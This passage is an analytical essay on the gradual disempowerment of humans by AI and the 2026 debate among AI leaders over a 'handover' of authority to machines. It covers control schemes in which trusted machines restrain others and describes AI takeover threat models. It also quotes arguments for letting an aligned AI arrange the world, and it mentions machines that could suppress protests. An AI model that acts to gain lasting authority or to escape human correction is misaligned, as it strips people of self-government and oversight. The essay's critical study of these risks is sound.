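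A belief that nothing can be done may also fulfil itself. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports on an October lecture by Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser. He said that people in the industry have largely accepted that machines will replace humans as the main force in society. He argued that they accept this because they think it is inevitable, even if they don't think it is good. If he is right, some of the people best placed to prevent it may not try.

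### Authority without the work

Some people who expect machines to do nearly everything still think humans need not lose authority as a result. Shareholders control companies they have never worked for. Retired people do no paid work, yet politicians compete for their votes. On this view, people could stay in charge by owning the machines and electing the government.

Neither example settles the matter. Retired people live among workers who expect to retire one day and want the state to treat pensioners well. As for owners, Kulveit and colleagues cite the writer Beren Millidge's point that the English landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite its strong start. Suppose landowners hold 90 per cent of a country's wealth and their wealth grows by 3 per cent a year, while industrial wealth grows by 10 per cent. After 50 years the landowners are more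 than four times as rich as before, but their share has fallen to 25 per cent.

An owner today could avoid that by buying shares in everything, including the companies that make the machines, and reinvesting the returns. Most people could not, because they own little beyond a home and a pension. So the argument about owners better explains how some people might keep their authority than how people in general might.

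Even people who own a great deal can lose influence. In 1997 the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, actual control over what happens. People with formal authority lose real authority when another party knows much more than they do. Shareholders who cannot judge a plan will usually approve it, so whoever wrote the plan has in effect made the decision. The British monarch still has the formal right to refuse any bill Parliament passes, but no monarch has used it since 1708.

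The objection is still right that people can control work without doing it. Shareholders can control a company if they understand roughly how well it is doing and can find other managers. Voters could control a government that runs on machines if they had independent advice, a choice of suppliers, and some people able to run essential services during a change of supplier. These conditions are hard to meet, but meeting them would take much less effort than having people do all the work.

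### When people can no longer regain their influence

A loss of influence is much worse if people can't reverse it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) calls disempowerment permanent only if humanity has lost both its meaningful influence over the long-run course of civilisation and every realistic means of regaining it. This could happen even if people survived and prospered.

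People could lose their influence in three steps. They transfer important authority to machines, their ability to shape events declines, and then they lose the means of restoring it. Evidence for one step is not evidence for the next, because people who delegate a great deal may still have real power over decisions, alternatives to the machines they use, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

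Japan shows that people can have little influence for a time without losing it permanently. After the country's defeat in 1945, its people had little say over their government because the Allied occupiers could overrule it. Japan regained sovereignty in 1952. The occupiers had intended to leave, and the country still had officials, teachers and engineers who could run it.

Skills are one means of recovery that people could lose without noticing. If hospitals gave all diagnosis to machines this year, doctors could take it back within weeks. Thirty years later, most of those doctors would have retired, and a hospital that wanted to replace its machines would need to train new doctors, which takes about ten years, with hardly anyone left to teach them. The law might still give the health minister formal authority to switch off the machines, but the minister would have very little effective authority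 if thousands of patients would die before doctors could take over.

The claim that a loss of influence would be permanent is the hardest part of the argument to support, because it requires ruling out a revolt, a change of heart among the owners, and a later invention that helps people recover. Kulveit and colleagues explain how influence could fall and give reasons why it might stay low, such as machines that can stop a protest before it starts. They don't estimate how likely this is. The AI researcher Andrew Critch, whom they quote, gave a 50 per cent chance that people would gradually cede control in a way that led to extinction, but that is his personal judgement.

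### Remedies and their authors' doubts

Kulveit and colleagues first want researchers to measure the problem. Statistical offices could record AI's share of the economy separately from the shares that go to workers and capital. Researchers could track how many major company decisions machines make, how much popular entertainment they create, and whether laws are becoming too complicated for people to follow. These figures could give early warning, but it is hard to know what level would be dangerous because there is no society without human participation to compare with.

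Governments could also limit what machines do. They could require people to make critical decisions, restrict the property that AI systems may own, and tax AI revenue to support people and pay for their participation in important work. Requiring human decisions would achieve little if tired officials approved whatever they saw. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps, for two reasons. Each limit gives up something valuable, and the more it gives up, the more firms will try to evade it. And if only some countries adopt the limits, the most powerful economies may be the ones where people have the least influence.

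Other proposals would directly increase people's influence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest making democratic procedures faster and more representative, making laws and AI outputs easier for people to understand, and using AI delegates to argue for each person's interests. They also want better tools for forecasting and bargaining, including markets in which people bet on what would follow from a decision, so that humanity can see where it is heading and change course. But whoever runs the delegates or the forecasts would gain influence over the people who rely on them.

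In the tax example, a government could give households shares in the machines instead of a yearly payment. That would make their income harder to withdraw, though a government with enough control over courts and police could still seize the shares. Owning shares would not help anyone better understand what the machines were doing.

Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, or a convincing picture of a society that uses very capable machines throughout and still leaves people with real influence. They call for research on how to keep a whole civilisation of people and machines aligned with what people want, but this describes the goal more than a way to reach it.

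### The case for and against a handover

People might also choose to give machines lasting authority over how society is run, a decision called a handover. In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about whether anyone wanted a handover.

The case for giving machines authority starts from the harm that human decisions do. If doctors made a fatal mistake in 2 of every 1,000 serious cases and a machine made one in only 1 of every 1,000, a country that treats a million such cases a year would lose 1,000 more lives annually by leaving the decisions to doctors. Supporters of this view compare the choice to self-driving cars, according to *AI leaders push back on Anthropic vision* (Mills, 2026). They argue that people should drive much less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers. Likewise, they argue, it would be irrational, or even unethical,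 to refuse machines control once they can prevent disasters better than anyone.

The essayist Scott Alexander has taken the argument much further. In a passage quoted in *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), he says that if people had built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. He suggests simply asking it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

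Self-driving cars are a weak analogy for this larger proposal. They make millions of similar journeys, so researchers can compare their crashes with those of human drivers. Researchers can't make the same kind of comparison between societies ruled by machines and societies ruled by people. A passenger also chooses where the car goes, and Alexander would give that choice away.

Ruxandra Teslo, a writer, objects that most of humanity has never consented to such a regime. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean under it, or how people could establish that the machine was benevolent. People might live comfortably but would no longer decide where their civilisation was going. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." OpenAI's Sam Altman said, "I want people to have the agency over the future."

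Many who expect a handover to AI do not welcome it. Teslo describes a person at a large AI company who told her that he did not prefer permanent rule by an AI, but that he saw no other option once superintelligence existed, and that it was better than everyone dying. His prediction that people will be unable to avoid AI rule doesn't show that they ought to choose it.

### What each company has said

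Mills, citing unnamed people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic, reports that some employees have come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand over authority to superintelligent systems. She also describes an old company slide, revealed in a lawsuit, that called Anthropic's vision of a better world a "utopia ruled by god in a box". The sources do not show how many employees hold this view about handing over authority. Jan Leike, a safety researcher who joined Anthropic in 2024, has publicly rejected it.

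Dario Amodei's critics can point to some of his remarks. In February he said that in life-critical and safety-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. But he has also said that there will be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. A spokesperson told Mills that Anthropic trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei answered on the day the report appeared, in a post that NDTV Profit reproduced. He called handing government to AI a terrible idea. He wrote that people have defended autocracy for thousands of years by claiming that it makes better or faster decisions, and that the reply to that claim "applies word for word against governance by AI". He argued that even if the claim were true, people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency.

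He distinguished this from automating particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He thinks such automation will save many lives, but that it may make sense to slow it where it eliminates too many jobs. He does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build its successors without meaningful human supervision. People may also want to keep some activities for themselves even when machines are better at them.

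Amodei accused some rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. The accusation has some merit, because in their remarks neither Altman nor Wang explained how people would keep control while their companies sell systems that do more and more of the work. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon has written that organisations end up giving more of themselves to AI whatever their original goals. Mills also reports that some AI leaders fear talk of a handover will add to a public backlash, which gives every company a commercial reason to reject the idea. That reason applies to Anthropic as much as to OpenAI and Meta, and in August Anthropic had itself set its coding program to act by default without asking the user to approve each step.

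Amodei's distinction rebuts the charge that he wants machines to rule, but it does not address gradual disempowerment. Governing consists largely of tasks, such as forecasting a budget, drafting a law, judging an appeal or deciding whom the police should watch. A country could automate each of these for good reasons, without voting for a handover, and leave its ministers with little power beyond signing what the machines produce. Amodei writes that companies, governments and individual consumers should all make some of the decisions about automation, but many separate decisions could produce the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

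Ball makes a similar point in OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay based on his lecture and labeled as his own views. He imagines a company whose machines do research, negotiate contracts and allocate money better than any competitor that still relies on people. If human involvement only slows the company down, its owners have a strong reason to give up control. If this happened everywhere, markets might come to serve machines at least as much as people. In his example, nobody votes for a handover, and every company could truthfully say it opposed one.

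### Whether there is a stable alternative

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks the companies that reject a handover have nothing to put in its place. He considers Amodei's denial sincere and consistent with Amodei's earlier public statements. But every alternative he knows of seems to him either worse than a handover or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligent AI in the first place.

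Mowshowitz tests this against an essay by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who proposes that people keep control by using trustworthy machines to monitor and restrain the others. The trustworthy machines would have to stay far enough ahead that no misaligned machine could endanger the world. Mowshowitz calls the essay excellent of its type, but notes that the plan needs a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak knows no good way to set or enforce one. OpenAI's later proposal to limit how far AI surpasses people leaves a similar gap.

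Mowshowitz argues by elimination, so the strength of his conclusion depends on how complete his list of alternatives is. He writes that it would be good for someone to find a better plan, which suggests he doesn't claim to have proved that none exists. His challenge still applies to every company that means to build superintelligence, including those that promise to keep people in control. They have to explain why a society that leaves the final decisions to people would not lose out to one that doesn't.

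Civilian control of the armed forces shows that a group can go on obeying others even when it could take over. Soldiers in a democracy have nearly all the weapons, and in some countries they have obeyed elected governments for centuries. But soldiers also need civilians to pay, feed and supply them, and many share their neighbours' belief that a coup would be wrong. Machines that ran the whole economy would not need anyone's taxes or food. Their obedience would depend more on whether training could give them something as reliable as a soldier's loyalty to the constitution, which is the same question that arose earlier about correction.

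### Three ways of giving up control

If machines do nearly all the work of a country's government a century from now, whether its people have shaped the future depends on what "shaping" means. It could mean getting an outcome because they chose it, or keeping the power to change that choice.

| | People got the outcome they chose | People can still change course |
|---|---|---|
| Authority lent to machines | Yes, if the machines do as people ask | Yes, if they can really take it back |
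| Authority given for good | Yes, if the machine delivers | No |
| Drift that nobody chose | No, even if the result is pleasant | Only if they act before it is too late |

In the first country, people lend machines authority for five years at a time. The Roman Republic similarly gave a dictator sweeping powers in an emergency for no more than six months. If the machines do as people ask, these people have shaped the future in both senses, as long as they can actually take the authority back. The government could test this by having people run the hospitals and the power grid without the machines for a week each year. If it were never willing to try, it would have good reason to doubt that people could manage without them.

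Lending power to machines can also give better results. Suppose a year under human government is worth 1, a year under machines is worth 1.1, and each year there is a 1 per cent chance that the machines go badly wrong, after which every year is worth nothing until someone replaces them. Over a century, human government is worth 100. Government by machines that nobody can replace is worth about 69 on average. If people always replace faulty machines after one lost year, machine government is worth about 109 on average.

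The figures favour people because they leave out the risk that human government goes permanently wrong. If human government also carried a 1 per cent yearly risk of an irreversible disaster, such as a nuclear war, it would be worth only about 63, and even the machines that nobody could replace would do better. The case for a permanent handover therefore depends on how dangerous its supporters think people are. They could add that people might take back authority by mistake, or that a would-be dictator might abuse the power to do so.

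In the second country, people agree on a future, give a machine permanent authority to bring it about, and get what they asked for. They have shaped the future as fully as anyone could, if that means getting the outcome they chose. But they have no further influence over it, because they used their power once and then gave it up. Under Alexander's proposal, they would not even choose the outcome, since they would choose only the machine and leave the future to it.

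People often count a binding choice as their own, as when someone signs a will that takes effect after their death. But John Stuart Mill argued in 1859 that nobody should be free to sell themselves into slavery, because that one free act would end all their later freedom. A permanent handover of control to machines would bind not only the people who chose it but everyone born afterwards. Its defenders can reply that every generation leaves its children with things they cannot undo, and that a child whom a machine saves from a fatal disease gains many choices. But if the handover turned out to be a mistake, people who later wanted something else could not reverse it.

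In the third country, nobody decided that machines should govern. Firms cut their costs, officials used the best advice available, voters asked for shorter hospital queues, and after a few decades people no longer had much effect on what happened. They have not shaped the future in either sense. They may be healthier and richer than their grandparents, but that can happen without anyone choosing it. If they notice while they can still take back control, they can make a choice, either by reversing the change or by deciding to keep what they have, though they would need people who still knew how to run the country.
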